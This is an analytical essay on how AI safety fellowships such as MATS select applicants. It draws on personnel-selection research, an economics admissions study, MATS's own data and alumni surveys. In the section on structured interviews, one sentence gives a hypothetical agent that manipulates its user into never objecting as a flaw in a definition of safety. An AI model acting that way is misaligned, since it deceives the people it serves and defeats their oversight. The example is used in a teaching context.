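Analysts made the same mistake with other methods. They often calculated the correction for range restriction from the few studies that tested applicants, then applied it to all of them. Suppose 100 equally large studies show an average correlation of 0.30 after the adjustment for rating error. In 20 of them, the employer hired on the test, and applicants' scores were 1.6 times as spread out as employees' scores. In the other 80, the two groups' scores were equally spread out. Correcting all 100 studies gives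 0.45, while correcting only the 20 that need it gives 0.33. In a European analysis of cognitive tests, the adjustment for rating error raised the observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.40, and the correction for range restriction raised it to 0.62, although 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. Sackett and colleagues make only the first adjustment, which gives 0.40.

The new approach to range restriction doesn't explain every fall in the table. The largest, from 0.54 to 0.33 for work samples, reflects better data. The old figure came from a review published in 1974, before researchers had developed modern methods of pooling studies. The new one comes from 54 studies of more than 10,000 people, compiled without any correction for range restriction, so criticisms of the new approach don't apply to it.

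A fellowship can make the same mistake if it uses its admission rate to estimate how much more widely scores vary among applicants than among fellows. Across 174 colleges, the average offer rate was 62 percent. If colleges had chosen on the SAT alone, that rate would imply that applicants' SAT scores were 1.54 times as spread out as those of enrolled students, but the actual ratio was 1.2. The earlier example, in which a test's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.5 to 0.21 when a program admits the top 5 percent, also assumed that the program chose on the test alone. If the program instead chose on something that correlates 0.5 with both the test and the outcome, the correlation among fellows would be about 0.36. A weak correlation among fellows therefore does not always mean that the correlation among applicants is strong.

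### The replies to Sackett

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the reasons for not correcting studies of current employees for range restriction, and pointed to settings where that restriction would be substantial. Sackett's team answered that it supports a correction whenever researchers know how the employer originally chose the employees. Published studies usually don't report this, and the team would rather underestimate validity slightly than overestimate it by a lot.

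*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the corrections as conceptually sound and denies that cognitive tests are much less valid than people had thought. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had moved further from that position in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, lowering the validity estimate for cognitive tests from 0.31 to 0.23.

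Both sides accept the formulas but disagree about how strongly the original hiring decisions depended on something similar to the test. Sackett and colleagues tried assumptions that favor their critics, in which every employer had hired the top 5 percent on a method correlating 0.5 with the test and supervisors' ratings were less reliable. This raised the estimate for cognitive tests from 0.31 to 0.36, well short of the old figure of 0.51. To defend that figure, a critic would have to show that employers had been hiring on something very close to a cognitive test. That seems unlikely for most employers, but the 2023 exchange didn't settle the question, and because many of the studies are decades old, the records that would settle it may no longer exist.

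Another objection matters more for research. Hunter's 0.51 came from jobs of medium complexity, while Sackett's team included all jobs, to compare cognitive tests fairly with methods that nobody had analyzed by complexity. Some critics think this also lowered the estimate. If they are right that cognitive tests predict better in harder jobs, 0.31 is too low for research. But people who apply to a theory fellowship have usually done well on such tests for years. Their scores vary much less than those of applicants for ordinary jobs, which would weaken the correlation.

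### What the outcome was, and how much the estimates vary

Most of these studies used a supervisor's rating of overall performance as the outcome. The US Employment Service tested about 86 percent of the people in the cognitive testing data behind the revised estimate, and it used one standard rating form for every job. Simpler jobs also make up a larger share of such research because it is easier to find many people who do them.

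A supervisor in an ordinary job sees a worker finish many similar tasks and usually knows within days whether a task went well, while a mentor in conceptual research sees one unfinished project. Supervisors already agree less about complex jobs, where their ratings correlate at 0.48 on average, compared with 0.60 for simple ones. The published estimates describe how well a selection method would predict ratings that contained no error. If two mentors' ratings correlate at 0.3, a program that compares its structured interview scores with one mentor's ratings would find a correlation of about 0.23 instead of the published 0.42.

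A correlation describes the whole range of performance, but a fellowship may care mainly about the top. Suppose a program wants the best 5 percent of its applicants and admits the 5 percent who score highest in a structured interview with a validity of 0.42. If interview scores and performance follow bell curves, about 20 percent of those admitted will be among the best 5 percent, compared with about 10 percent for an unstructured interview with a validity of 0.19 and 5 percent for random selection. The structured interview does four times as well as chance, but the program would still reject about four of every five applicants it most wants.

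The validity of structured interviews also varies a lot between employers. Sackett and colleagues estimate that their true validity is above 0.18 in nine settings out of ten. Structured interviews try to measure a wide range of qualities, according to a research summary by SIOP, the field's professional society, and this may be part of the reason. Work samples have a lower average validity but vary less, with nine in ten above 0.21. For unstructured interviews, the corresponding figure is about zero. A program that can't check its own results might reasonably prefer work samples, which are less likely to have almost no validity.

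### Applicants to an economics doctorate

Doctoral students are a closer comparison, because they too are newcomers judged years before they produce research. *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education* (Bai, Esche and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,320 applications to one leading economics program from 2013 to 2019. Each applicant had taken the GRE, a standardized test for graduate study, and had at least three referees, who each wrote a letter and rated the applicant's academic performance, research potential, intellectual potential and writing on a scale from "Exceptional" to "Top 50%".

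Bai and colleagues combined the GRE results into one score and the ratings and letters into another, weighting the parts to predict who got into a top-ten program. In their model, an applicant who was average on both scores had about a 13 percent chance of attending such a program. Raising the GRE score by one standard deviation increased this to 25 percent, and raising the referees' score by the same amount increased it to 32 percent, so committees gave more weight to referees than to tests.

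To see whether the committees were right, the researchers looked up which of the 2,456 people who applied between 2013 and 2015 later became assistant professors. Only 52 got a post in a top-ten department. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of such a post by about 1.9 for the referees' score and 1.8 for the GRE score. Among people who had attended similarly ranked doctoral programs, these figures fell to about 1.4 and 1.3, and the GRE effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers took this to suggest that referees' views are more useful than the test for identifying the very best people.

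That conclusion is plausible but rests on little evidence. There were only 52 successes, and the margins of error treat each year's applicants as one cluster, which is unreliable with only three years. Referees and the test did about equally well before the adjustment for doctoral program. The adjustment is also hard to interpret, since good applicants get into good programs partly because of their scores, so controlling for the program removes some of the effect the researchers want to measure.

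Using a post in a top department as the outcome also has a problem, because other economists decide who gets one, and they may share the tastes of the referees and the admission committees. Graduates of a few elite American universities were about twice as likely as other applicants to attend a top-ten program, and they later did better on the job market too. This could be because those universities had chosen well, or because everyone is impressed by the same names. The second explanation is worth taking seriously because the Dutch grant winners went on to more grants and professorships without publishing more. Bai and colleagues can't separate the two explanations with their data.

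Publications are a somewhat better outcome measure, though acceptance by a journal also depends on economists' tastes. Bai and colleagues summarize an earlier study by Grove and Wu, which found that economics students with higher quantitative GRE scores and more prominent recommenders published more in the long run. The admission committee's ratings also predicted who would finish the doctorate and publish.

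Research on the GRE also illustrates range restriction. Studies of students already admitted to top economics programs found little relation between GRE scores and later jobs, whereas a review of a much broader range of applicants found that the test predicted performance. In the data of Bai and colleagues, nobody with a quantitative score below the 85th percentile got a top-ten post, but the most successful group scored between the 90th and 94th percentiles, not above them. A theory mentor might see the same pattern with mathematics. An applicant who can't follow a proof will struggle, but if ten applicants all can, the mentor may learn very little by ranking them by speed.

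### Referees who write many letters

Referees often disagreed widely about the same applicant, even though applicants choose their own referees. They were also generous, with more than half of ratings putting the applicant in the top 5 percent. This fits AI safety hiring managers' complaint that every professor calls their students brilliant.

Some referees were more informative than others. About two thirds wrote only one letter in the seven years, while 7 percent wrote five or more and supplied about 30 percent of the letters. Referees who wrote several letters separated strong applicants from weak ones more sharply and gave somewhat lower ratings overall. More than half of those who wrote five or more were among the most highly ranked economists, compared with 12 percent of those who wrote one. Applicants with more of these referees were more likely to get into a top program than others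 with the same scores.

How a referee rated an applicant relative to the referee's other applicants also helped predict admission, beyond the rating itself. Applicants with longer letters were more successful, but referees did not write more for the people they rated higher. Applicants whose letters often used positive words were less likely to be admitted, perhaps because general praise replaces details about what the applicant has done.

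This is evidence about admission rather than later research, and well-known referees may simply have more influence. Students can also choose whom to ask, and those with three referees who wrote several letters had much higher GRE scores than those with none. Still, it supports asking for comparisons. A mentor could ask a referee to name, in confidence, the last three students they recommended for research and say whether this applicant is better than those students at finding flaws in their own arguments. A referee who has never recommended anyone can't answer, so the mentor can give their praise less weight.

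### What a conceptual fellowship can use

The case for structured questions applies best to mentored programs because it doesn't depend on the exact figures. In both the old and the new estimates, structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones. Many mentors hold interviews that resemble conversations, and some spend them brainstorming. Like other unstructured interviews, these may have a validity of only about 0.19.

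A conceptual mentor can structure an interview without making it dull. For example, the mentor could define a safe agent as one that never does anything its user would object to, then ask every applicant for a case in which this definition gives the wrong answer. An applicant gets one point for a case that works, such as an agent that persuades its user not to object to anything, a second for explaining which part of the definition is at fault, a third for repairing it, and a fourth for finding the weakness of the repair. Two interviewers score the answer separately before discussing it. After a few interviews, applicants will start to hear the question in advance, so the mentor needs several of similar difficulty, and some applicants will get an easier one.

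Sackett and colleagues distinguish questions about what a candidate has done, which suit people with experience, from questions about what they would do in an imagined situation, which suit people without it. It is unclear whether both kinds predict equally well. A newcomer to alignment research can describe how they reacted when someone refuted an idea in their physics thesis, but that is evidence about how they would do alignment research only if the habit transfers.

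Structured interviews may also be fairer than tests. Sackett and colleagues report that the average scores of White and Black Americans differ by 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.23 in structured interviews. By their estimates, an employer who replaced a cognitive test with a structured interview would reject fewer Black applicants and predict performance at least as well.

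The benefit of combining methods also carries over to fellowships. Sackett and colleagues (2023) calculated the average validity of all possible combinations of one to five methods, drawn from cognitive tests, structured interviews, questionnaires about a person's history, and tests of conscientiousness and integrity. The average was 0.47 on the revised estimates and 0.51 on the old ones, so the revision lowered validity much less for combinations than for single methods. A fellowship could add up scores from a written problem, a structured interview and referees' comparisons, using weights fixed in advance. Research cited by Bai and colleagues has often found that formulas combine such information better than people do. The gain depends on the methods measuring different things, though, so having three mentors judge the same essay would not help as much.

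Using several independent judges helps in the same way as using several projects. In ordinary jobs, supervisors' ratings correlate at about 0.52, so the average rating from three supervisors has a reliability of 0.76. If mentors' scores correlate at 0.3, the average from three mentors has a reliability of 0.56. A fellowship that judges conceptual work therefore needs more judges than an employer to get the same reliability, but it usually has fewer.

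The estimate of 0.33 for work samples is harder to use, because all but one of the 54 studies behind it tested current employees, who already knew the job. Sackett and colleagues say that work samples and tests of job knowledge generally don't suit entry-level hiring when people will learn the skills after they start. Most newcomers to conceptual alignment research are in this position, so a program that uses a problem like ELK as a work sample should probably apply the estimate only to experienced applicants.

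## What fellowships found when they checked their own selection

Fellowship applicants have shorter track records than most employees or doctoral applicants, so the most relevant evidence would come from a fellowship that compared its applicants' scores with how its fellows later performed. Someone has done this with MATS's records, and two student groups have tried it on a smaller scale.

The MATS check is the unsigned analysis, dated May 10, 2026, that is the source of several figures in earlier sections. Its 31 short studies use applications from five cohorts, mentors' ratings, grades for research plans, records of alumni publications and a 2025 alumni survey. The author presumably works at or with MATS, because the analysis uses internal records and makes recommendations for the autumn 2026 intake. An AI system seems to have done much of the work, since the notes include references to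 "project memory" and to a file with the name that Anthropic's coding assistant uses for its instructions. According to the notes, the author also found and fixed a software bug before starting that would have emptied the column showing which applicants mentors wanted.

The acceptance rate in the analysis is consistent with the rate MATS reports, which makes the data more likely to be real but doesn't confirm any of the correlations.

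### How MATS chose fellows in summer 2026

The summer 2026 intake, MATS's tenth, was the first with a central review of all applications before the streams saw them. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed an initial screen by a language model. In the second stage, a language model graded the applications against written criteria, and 804 people then applied to particular streams. This stage removed 1,187 people, most of them before any mentor had read their application. Mentors showed some interest in 519 of the remaining applicants, for instance by inviting them to a test or an interview, and ranked 189. MATS offered places to 126 of these and put the other 63 on a waiting list, according to the analysis.

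*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the composite score that decided which empirical-track applicants got through. Research skills count for 50 percent, technical execution for 35 and soft skills for 15. The research score falls by 15 percent if the applicant's experience is in a field adjacent to the streams' work, and by 40 percent if it is in a distant one. Mathematics is a fifth of technical execution, so it makes up only 7 percent of the total score. A pure mathematician would do badly on this formula, which is reasonable for an empirical stream but would be counterproductive for a theoretical one.

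Of the applicants, 687 ticked Theory as one of their tracks. Of these, 600 passed the first screen, 229 reached the streams, 75 were on some mentor's list and 36 received an offer. But applicants could tick several tracks and receive an offer from any stream. People who ticked Empirical received 107 of the 126 offers, so at least 17 of the 36 must have ticked both. Some of them probably joined empirical streams, so the number of new theory fellows may be well below 36.

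Mentors ranked about a third of the Theory applicants who reached them, compared with 23 percent of the Empirical ones. Yet only 48 percent of the ranked Theory applicants got an offer, compared with 73 percent of the ranked Empirical applicants. Theory streams may have had fewer places, but the analysis doesn't cover this.

### What predicted a place on a mentor's list

Most of the analysis tests whether a score predicts that at least one stream will rank the applicant. This is a weak outcome measure, because a mentor's ranking is only a prediction that the applicant will do good work. If every mentor overvalued confidence, a test of confidence would get a high AUC.

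*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite score among all 1,683 applicants who ticked Empirical, and 0.68 among the 791 who went on to apply to streams. The first figure is too high because MATS used the score to decide which applicants reached the mentors, and mentors could not rank the others. The second is probably too low because that decision had already removed most of the low scorers, a problem known as range restriction. The true value presumably lies between the two.

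The test of research taste is closer to what a conceptual mentor wants to know, although MATS gave it only to applicants for empirical streams. Among the 393 people who took it, the test had an AUC of 0.63 and the composite score had an AUC of 0.62. Applicants whom mentors ranked averaged 54.2 on the test, and the others averaged 50.4. According to *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, a quarter of the unranked applicants scored above 55, more than the typical ranked applicant.

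The test and the composite score were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, but the margin of error just includes no improvement.

The AUC of 0.63 is hard to interpret. It includes the 24 people whom graders had labeled as cheating, who scored high but were rarely ranked, so the figure for honest applicants is probably a few points higher. But each stream chose whether to use the test, and its mentors presumably saw the scores. The AUC may therefore reflect how much weight mentors gave the test, and would be little evidence of whether that weight was justified.

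A written test for the policy and governance tracks is perhaps the closest to a test of conceptual writing, since it involves argument and no experiments. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.53 for it, barely better than chance. Only 82 people took the test and mentors ranked only 16 of them, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.69. In the same tracks, the research skills grade, based on the application, had an AUC of 0.79 among 423 people. The comparison favors the grade because the grade helped decide who reached the mentors, while the test came later and covered only people who had already passed the earlier screening.

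Some basic facts about applicants predicted mentors' rankings as well as the tests did. According to the analysis, mentors ranked 19.6 percent of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2 percent of everyone else. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2 percent of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2 percent of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the streams, the ratio was smaller, but mentors still ranked 25.9 percent of returning applicants and 14.6 percent of first-timers. Those who reapplied may have been stronger from the start, like rejected scientists who apply for a second grant, but either way a rejection from MATS is a poor reason to give up.

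*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that a score for how well an applicant's priorities matched a reference set had an AUC of 0.65, while the number of kinds of AI safety activity the applicant listed had an AUC of 0.53. A mentor who wants independent thinkers might worry about the priorities score, because applicants can score lower if they have thought hard about priorities and reached unusual conclusions.

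The language model also advised each stream on its applicants. *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model had recommended 97.7 percent of the applicants whom streams later ranked, but also 91 percent of all applications (8,340 of 9,143). Recommending the same number at random would therefore have caught about 91 percent of the ranked applicants. Streams did rank strongly recommended applicants more often, at 5.9 percent, compared with 2.1 percent of those the model recommended weakly and 0.7 percent of those it advised against.

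Combining weak signals takes little effort, and any fellowship could do it. *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counted how many of five scores, including the composite and the research-taste test, were above the median for each applicant. Mentors ranked 9 percent of applicants with no scores above the median and 67 percent of those with all five above it. But the second group had only 24 people, all of whom had taken the research-taste test, which mainly went to applicants some stream was already considering. Over the whole pool, the count predicted ranking no better than the composite score alone (both had an AUC of 0.68).

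### What predicted mentors' ratings

The more useful comparison is with mentors' final ratings of fellows. The summer 2026 cohort had barely started at the time of the analysis, so this part covers the three cohorts before it. The table combines results from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, which examines a commercial coding test, and *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which puts all the available application data into one formula. The last column gives the calculated share of the variation in ratings that the same number of random inputs would explain on average.

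| MATS cohort | Coding test and admission (AUC) | Coding test and ratings (correlation) | Variation in ratings that the application data explain | Expected from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 8% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 34% | 14% |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 26% | 17% |

The coding test helped decide who got into MATS, but it did not predict who would impress their mentor. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it much less weight.

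The text beside the fourth column gives the share explained as under 25 percent, which contradicts two of the three figures. Those figures are too high because the formula was fitted to between 55 and 67 fellows and then judged on the same fellows. A formula with enough inputs will always find some pattern in a group that small. This one seems to have had five inputs in cohort 7 and nine in the other cohorts. If so, random numbers would have done as well in cohort 7 as the real applications did. The standard correction for this lowers the three figures to roughly 0, 23 and 12 percent, so "under 25%" may be about right, though the analysis doesn't give this reason.

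Human reviewers did better than these results suggest. In cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers scored each application for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that the four scores explained 16 and 18 percent of the variation in ratings. With the same correction, both figures fall to about 12 percent, a correlation of about 0.35. Reviewers who had only read an application achieved this decent result in both cohorts. A language model's counts of how many skills the applicant had at each level explained 5 and 6 percent, about as much as random numbers would. The model's full grading scheme for 2026 is more elaborate, and nobody had tried it on the older cohorts.

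References look less useful for predicting mentors' ratings than they did for getting ranked. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers cohort 9 only. The 32 fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. The gap is small, since half of all fellows scored between 6.75 and 8.25, and knowing whether a fellow had such a referee added nothing to what the four reviewers' scores already predicted. Fellows with an academic referee in machine learning were rated lower than the rest (7.18 against 7.67). The nine with a referee from another science or mathematics were rated higher (7.90 against 7.38), but nine people are too few to establish a difference.

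These findings concern only where the referee works. The analysis didn't look at what referees wrote or how they compared the applicant with others, which is what hiring managers say they rely on. A mentor can reasonably conclude that the referee's employer matters little, but can't conclude anything about the content of the reference.

The record for predicting publications is also mixed. In the analysis, AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.78 across four cohorts, and in the two most recent the strongest predictor was a reviewer's score for earlier publications. One of the prediction formulas used about nine inputs for only 21 fellows, so it could have separated those who published from those who did not fairly well by luck. Earlier publications also unsurprisingly predict later ones, which is of little help in judging newcomers to conceptual research, most of whom have not published.

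### Why a useful test can look useless among fellows

The coding result could still mislead a program into dropping a good test. Suppose a program scores applicants out of 10 for coding and for research ideas, and admits everyone whose scores add up to at least 12. A fellow with 9 for coding may have only 3 for ideas, but a fellow with 4 for coding must have at least 8. So among the fellows, weaker coders tend to have better ideas, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants, and mentors who value ideas will rate the weaker coders higher.

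In all three MATS cohorts, the coding score correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of mission alignment (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This may be because people who got in with poor coding scores were admitted for how much they cared about AI safety.

Selecting fellows can weaken the correlation between a coding test and mentors' ratings. For example, a program might admit the top 12 percent of applicants using a decision that correlates at 0.5 with the ratings and 0.45 with the test, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 implies. If the test correlates at 0.2 with the ratings among all applicants, the correlation among fellows will be about 0.02. If the correlation among applicants is 0.3, it will be about 0.14 among fellows.

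The average correlation across the three cohorts, of 198 fellows in all, was about −0.09, with a margin of error from −0.23 to 0.05. On these assumptions, the coding test could have a validity of 0.2, which would be useful, but probably not 0.3. If admission decisions predict ratings less well than assumed here, range restriction accounts for less of the low correlation, and the test looks worse. The recommendation to give the test less weight seems right, but the claim that it doesn't predict performance is too strong.

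A check against an outside test has the same problem. One stream gave applicants its own engineering test, designed independently of MATS's scoring, and 87 people completed it. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between their composite scores and their test results. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, based partly on the composite score, and the true correlation among them could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26.

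Fellows' records also don't cover the people MATS turned away, but there is some evidence from one small group. A mentor who runs a separate selection process had already trained 14 of the applicants whom the composite score rejected. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that eight of the 14 ended up on a mentor's list, mostly through that separate process. The mentor who trained them had watched them work for weeks and clearly disagreed with the score. This doesn't show that the score was wrong, since the same mentor also had a large part in choosing them. Finding out would require comparing their later research with that of people the score favored.

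### Scores and engagement at Yale and LSE

Student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, run introductory fellowships that consist of several weeks of reading and discussion. At Yale, the organizers scored applicants based on interviews and later found that the scores did not predict how engaged fellows became with the group.

Readers raised the problem of range restriction, since the Yale fellows were all applicants who had interviewed well. One pointed out that height is not closely related to pay among professional basketball players, but this doesn't mean teams should stop choosing tall players.

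The Yale organizers first gave each applicant one general score after the interview, but found that unconscious bias easily swayed it, so they broke it into parts. They then tried a checklist, and in its first round did not use it to choose anyone. This was a better experiment than anything in the MATS analysis, because a score that plays no part in admission is much less likely to be distorted among the people admitted, and the organizers can learn whether it works before they rely on it.

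Organizers of a similar fellowship at the London School of Economics (LSE) compared several selection criteria with later engagement. Applicants with high scores for their written answers were less engaged afterward. When the organizers separated the parts of that score, they traced the effect to open-mindedness and commitment. They had judged open-mindedness by asking applicants to describe a time when evidence changed their mind, which is very close to a question a conceptual mentor might ask.

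The organizers thought chance was the most likely explanation because the sample was small. They also suggested that open-minded students might prefer to read widely instead of committing to one group, and that committed students might spend their time on the optional readings and skip the social events. A reader suggested that the answers might instead reflect a readiness to go along with social pressure.

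The organizers had also described some of the other criteria as having no predictive power. A reader objected that a weak result is still some evidence, and that it is often sensible to act on weak evidence. The organizers agreed that their phrase was a simplification, but said the relationships were so close to zero that they would hardly change anyone's mind, and that every extra criterion takes up applicants' and organizers' time. The point about time is a good one for a theory stream with four places. If a mentor spends ten hours grading a question that has never been found to predict anything, those hours would be better spent talking to shortlisted applicants.

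The main weakness of both studies is that they judge success by whether students attend events and stay in touch. This is easy to count, but it measures whether a student liked the group rather than research aptitude. A student who reads the material, finds a serious flaw in it and stops coming would count as a failure at Yale or LSE, but might make an excellent conceptual researcher.

### How far to trust the MATS figures

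The unsigned analysis's tables often contradict its conclusions, and the most important contradiction affects a recommendation. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* describes a "strong floor", below which mentors almost never rank anyone, and suggests rejecting everyone under the 30th or 40th percentile of those who reach the streams, supposedly "without dropping anyone who had a real chance".

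Its own table divides 575 applicants into ten groups by composite score. Mentors ranked 19 percent of the lowest group and 7, 30, 2 and 28 percent of the next four. The four lowest groups contain about 33 of the 130 people mentors ranked, so a floor at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of them. Swings from 30 to 2 to 28 percent between neighboring groups of 50 or 60 people are very unlikely to be chance, which suggests an error in the data or the code.

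Other conclusions don't match the numbers beside them. The text about references describes government referees as a negative sign, but applicants who had one were more likely to be ranked (12.2 percent against 8.3 percent). *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* describes mathematics as counting strongly against applicants to streams on AI control and oversight, but the table shows a slight positive effect. The policy writing test is described as separating ranked applicants from the rest, but both groups had the same average and median score.

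*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* finds no visible improvement when MATS added some central review in cohort 9. But mentors rated 40 percent of that cohort 8 or higher, up from 25 percent of the previous cohort, and its average rating was the highest of the four cohorts. Different mentors rated each cohort, so the rise may not reflect better selection. The paper also gives two figures for how many people reached the streams, 804 in one part and 1,059 in another.

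The tables are more believable than the prose, since they look like direct output from the data and the errors seem to arise when a person or system summarizes them. A program that does its own analysis of this kind should have a person check every conclusion against its table, which would take an afternoon. A fellowship should confirm any figure here with MATS before acting on it.

### What is known about conceptual streams

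Almost none of this concerns conceptual research. The coding test, the research-taste test and the composite score were built for empirical work. The study of what different streams value covered only streams open to empirical applicants. The results for ratings and publications combine all fellows, most of whom did experiments. The analysis does not include a test of any selection problem of the type Hebbar and Soares set.

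*How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the composite score with the order in which each of 25 streams ranked its own chosen applicants. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. For the few streams that lean toward theory, they fell between about −0.5 and 0.25. With 5 to 13 applicants per stream, these correlations are all compatible with no relationship. They fit the suspicion that theory mentors are looking for something the composite score doesn't measure, but they hardly prove it.

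Theory mentors can't easily produce better evidence alone because there are so few theory fellows. If scores on a selection problem correlate at 0.3 with ratings among applicants, and range restriction reduces this to 0.14 among fellows, as in the example above, a program would need about 400 fellows for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. Even if all 36 people with an offer in summer 2026 had gone into theory streams, reaching 400 would take about eleven cohorts of that size, or nearly four years at three a year. By then, both the questions and the AI systems that applicants use to answer them would have changed.

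Several theory streams could get there sooner by pooling their records, and Yale's approach would make those records more informative. For example, each stream could add the same question to its application and have two outside graders score it. Mentors would not see the answers or grades until they had rated their fellows, so the question couldn't influence admissions or the mentors' ratings. Some range restriction would remain, because the mentors would still have admitted people on other evidence that overlaps with the question. Every applicant would also spend an hour or two on a question that can't help them get in, and the program would have to tell them so.

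## What alumni records can and cannot show about theorists

Pooled test results would take years to collect, but programs already know something about what their alumni did next. If most of the people theory mentors admitted went on to do good conceptual work, that would at least be encouraging. Much of the public evidence about fellows' careers comes from two of MATS's alumni surveys.

### The 2024 survey

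In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) answered. Of those who answered, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research during or since the program, most often a post on the forum LessWrong.

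About 56 of roughly 157 alumni said that they did alignment work, and 85 didn't answer. If none of those 85 did alignment work, the true share would be 36 percent, and if all of them did, it would be 90 percent. Neither extreme is likely. MATS later announced that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. That figure may include people who never answer surveys, because MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each alumnus worked. But it counts any job in the field, so it doesn't show how many do conceptual research.

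The survey's categories also depend on how people label their own jobs. One of the 72 reported working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful, as did two others who answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three described work on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. According to MATS, the third was working on "AI safety-boosting startups", which someone else might have labeled alignment.

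Of the alumni who had published, 78 percent thought their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS. Alumni valued their peers slightly more than their mentors, and 63 percent had met a research collaborator. A few reported harm. One complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a short talk took time from research, and another left feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community.

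### The 2025 survey

*Where do MATS alumni go?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS data, summarizes a survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. It doesn't give the number of people invited. MATS counted 446 fellows when it announced its summer 2026 program, so if it invited all of them, about 28 percent answered.

The figures for employers are probably wrong. According to the text, 50 to 80 percent or more of the respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organizations, but the table gives 83 to 100 percent. The table also puts at least half of every cohort, and all 18 respondents from one, at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. By its figures, about 95 percent of the 106 respondents work at a safety organization and 81 percent at a frontier lab, so at least three quarters would have to count as both. Members of a lab's safety team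 could, but that share is hard to believe. When MATS followed up its spring 2024 extension, it found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so. These columns need to be checked against the original answers before anyone uses them.

The figures for publications are more believable. They also allow a rough check on whether successful alumni are more likely to answer the survey, the possibility that leads the unsigned analysis to treat its results as an upper bound. All ten respondents from the fifth cohort had published since the program, but only 33 of the 51 people from that cohort in MATS's publication records had. In the sixth to eighth cohorts, 59 percent of respondents had published, compared with 70 percent of the people in the records. The records are newer than the survey, so recent fellows had more time to publish before the records were compiled.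 Successful alumni may therefore be overrepresented mainly among respondents from earlier cohorts, whose members have had longer to lose touch with the program, but ten people are too few to be sure.

When asked how the program had helped them, 32 respondents chose research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the text, connections and credentials came ahead of skill, which contradicts the table. The 21 references make it harder to use careers to check mentors' judgment because, as with the Dutch grants, that judgment may have helped to produce the careers.

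### Where the theorists went

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many alumni of the theory and agent-foundations streams still do conceptual work, moved to experiments, or left the field. Neither survey reports results by track. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job notice from September, describes the program's understanding of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be" and seeks someone to build reliable data on what fellows go on to do.

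The remaining evidence consists of individual cases. In the 2024 survey, one alumnus described their work as "prosaic agent foundations" with MIRI's agent foundations team. "Prosaic" presumably means that the work concerns AI systems like today's. Another, a graduate student, was applying game theory and decision theory to AI safety. A third was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. The published answers don't show which streams these people came from.

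Another alumnus was trying to work out how to break neural networks into parts. They believed that research on agent foundations could not start properly until interpretability worked, and that alignment research needed agent foundations. This person would count as having moved away from theory if alumni were classified by their daily work, but not if they were classified by its purpose. Classification is also harder because MATS's theory track now includes AI welfare and the theory of interpretability, and MATS describes some of the track's work as overlapping with experiments.

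MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* profiles 13 alumni. Thomas Larsen, the only one listed with a mentor from the early theory streams, worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Soares the following winter. He continued at MIRI, left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and is now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Larsen says that without MATS he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how agents should reason under deep uncertainty, because he liked the mathematics and had no view of his own about which problems mattered. After his time in Hubinger's stream, Johannes Treutlein, another of the 13, wrote a paper on scoring rules that reward honest predictions. He now does largely experimental work at Anthropic, stress-testing alignment methods.

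These two cases, like those of Refine's participants, show that people who start in conceptual work often end up elsewhere. They can't show how often, because MATS chose the profiles to advertise the program and had little reason to feature an alumnus who spent four years on a hard definition. MATS could do the count itself in a few days with a list of everyone admitted to a theory stream, a description of each person's current work, and two people to classify the descriptions independently.

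A closer comparison is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with alignment mentors. Its first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and lasted 12 weeks. The organizers judged that at least 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that the program had made a significant difference to 12. They expected some fellows to stay in the field, but thought it was largely too early to tell. Eight of the ten mentors who filled in a survey considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

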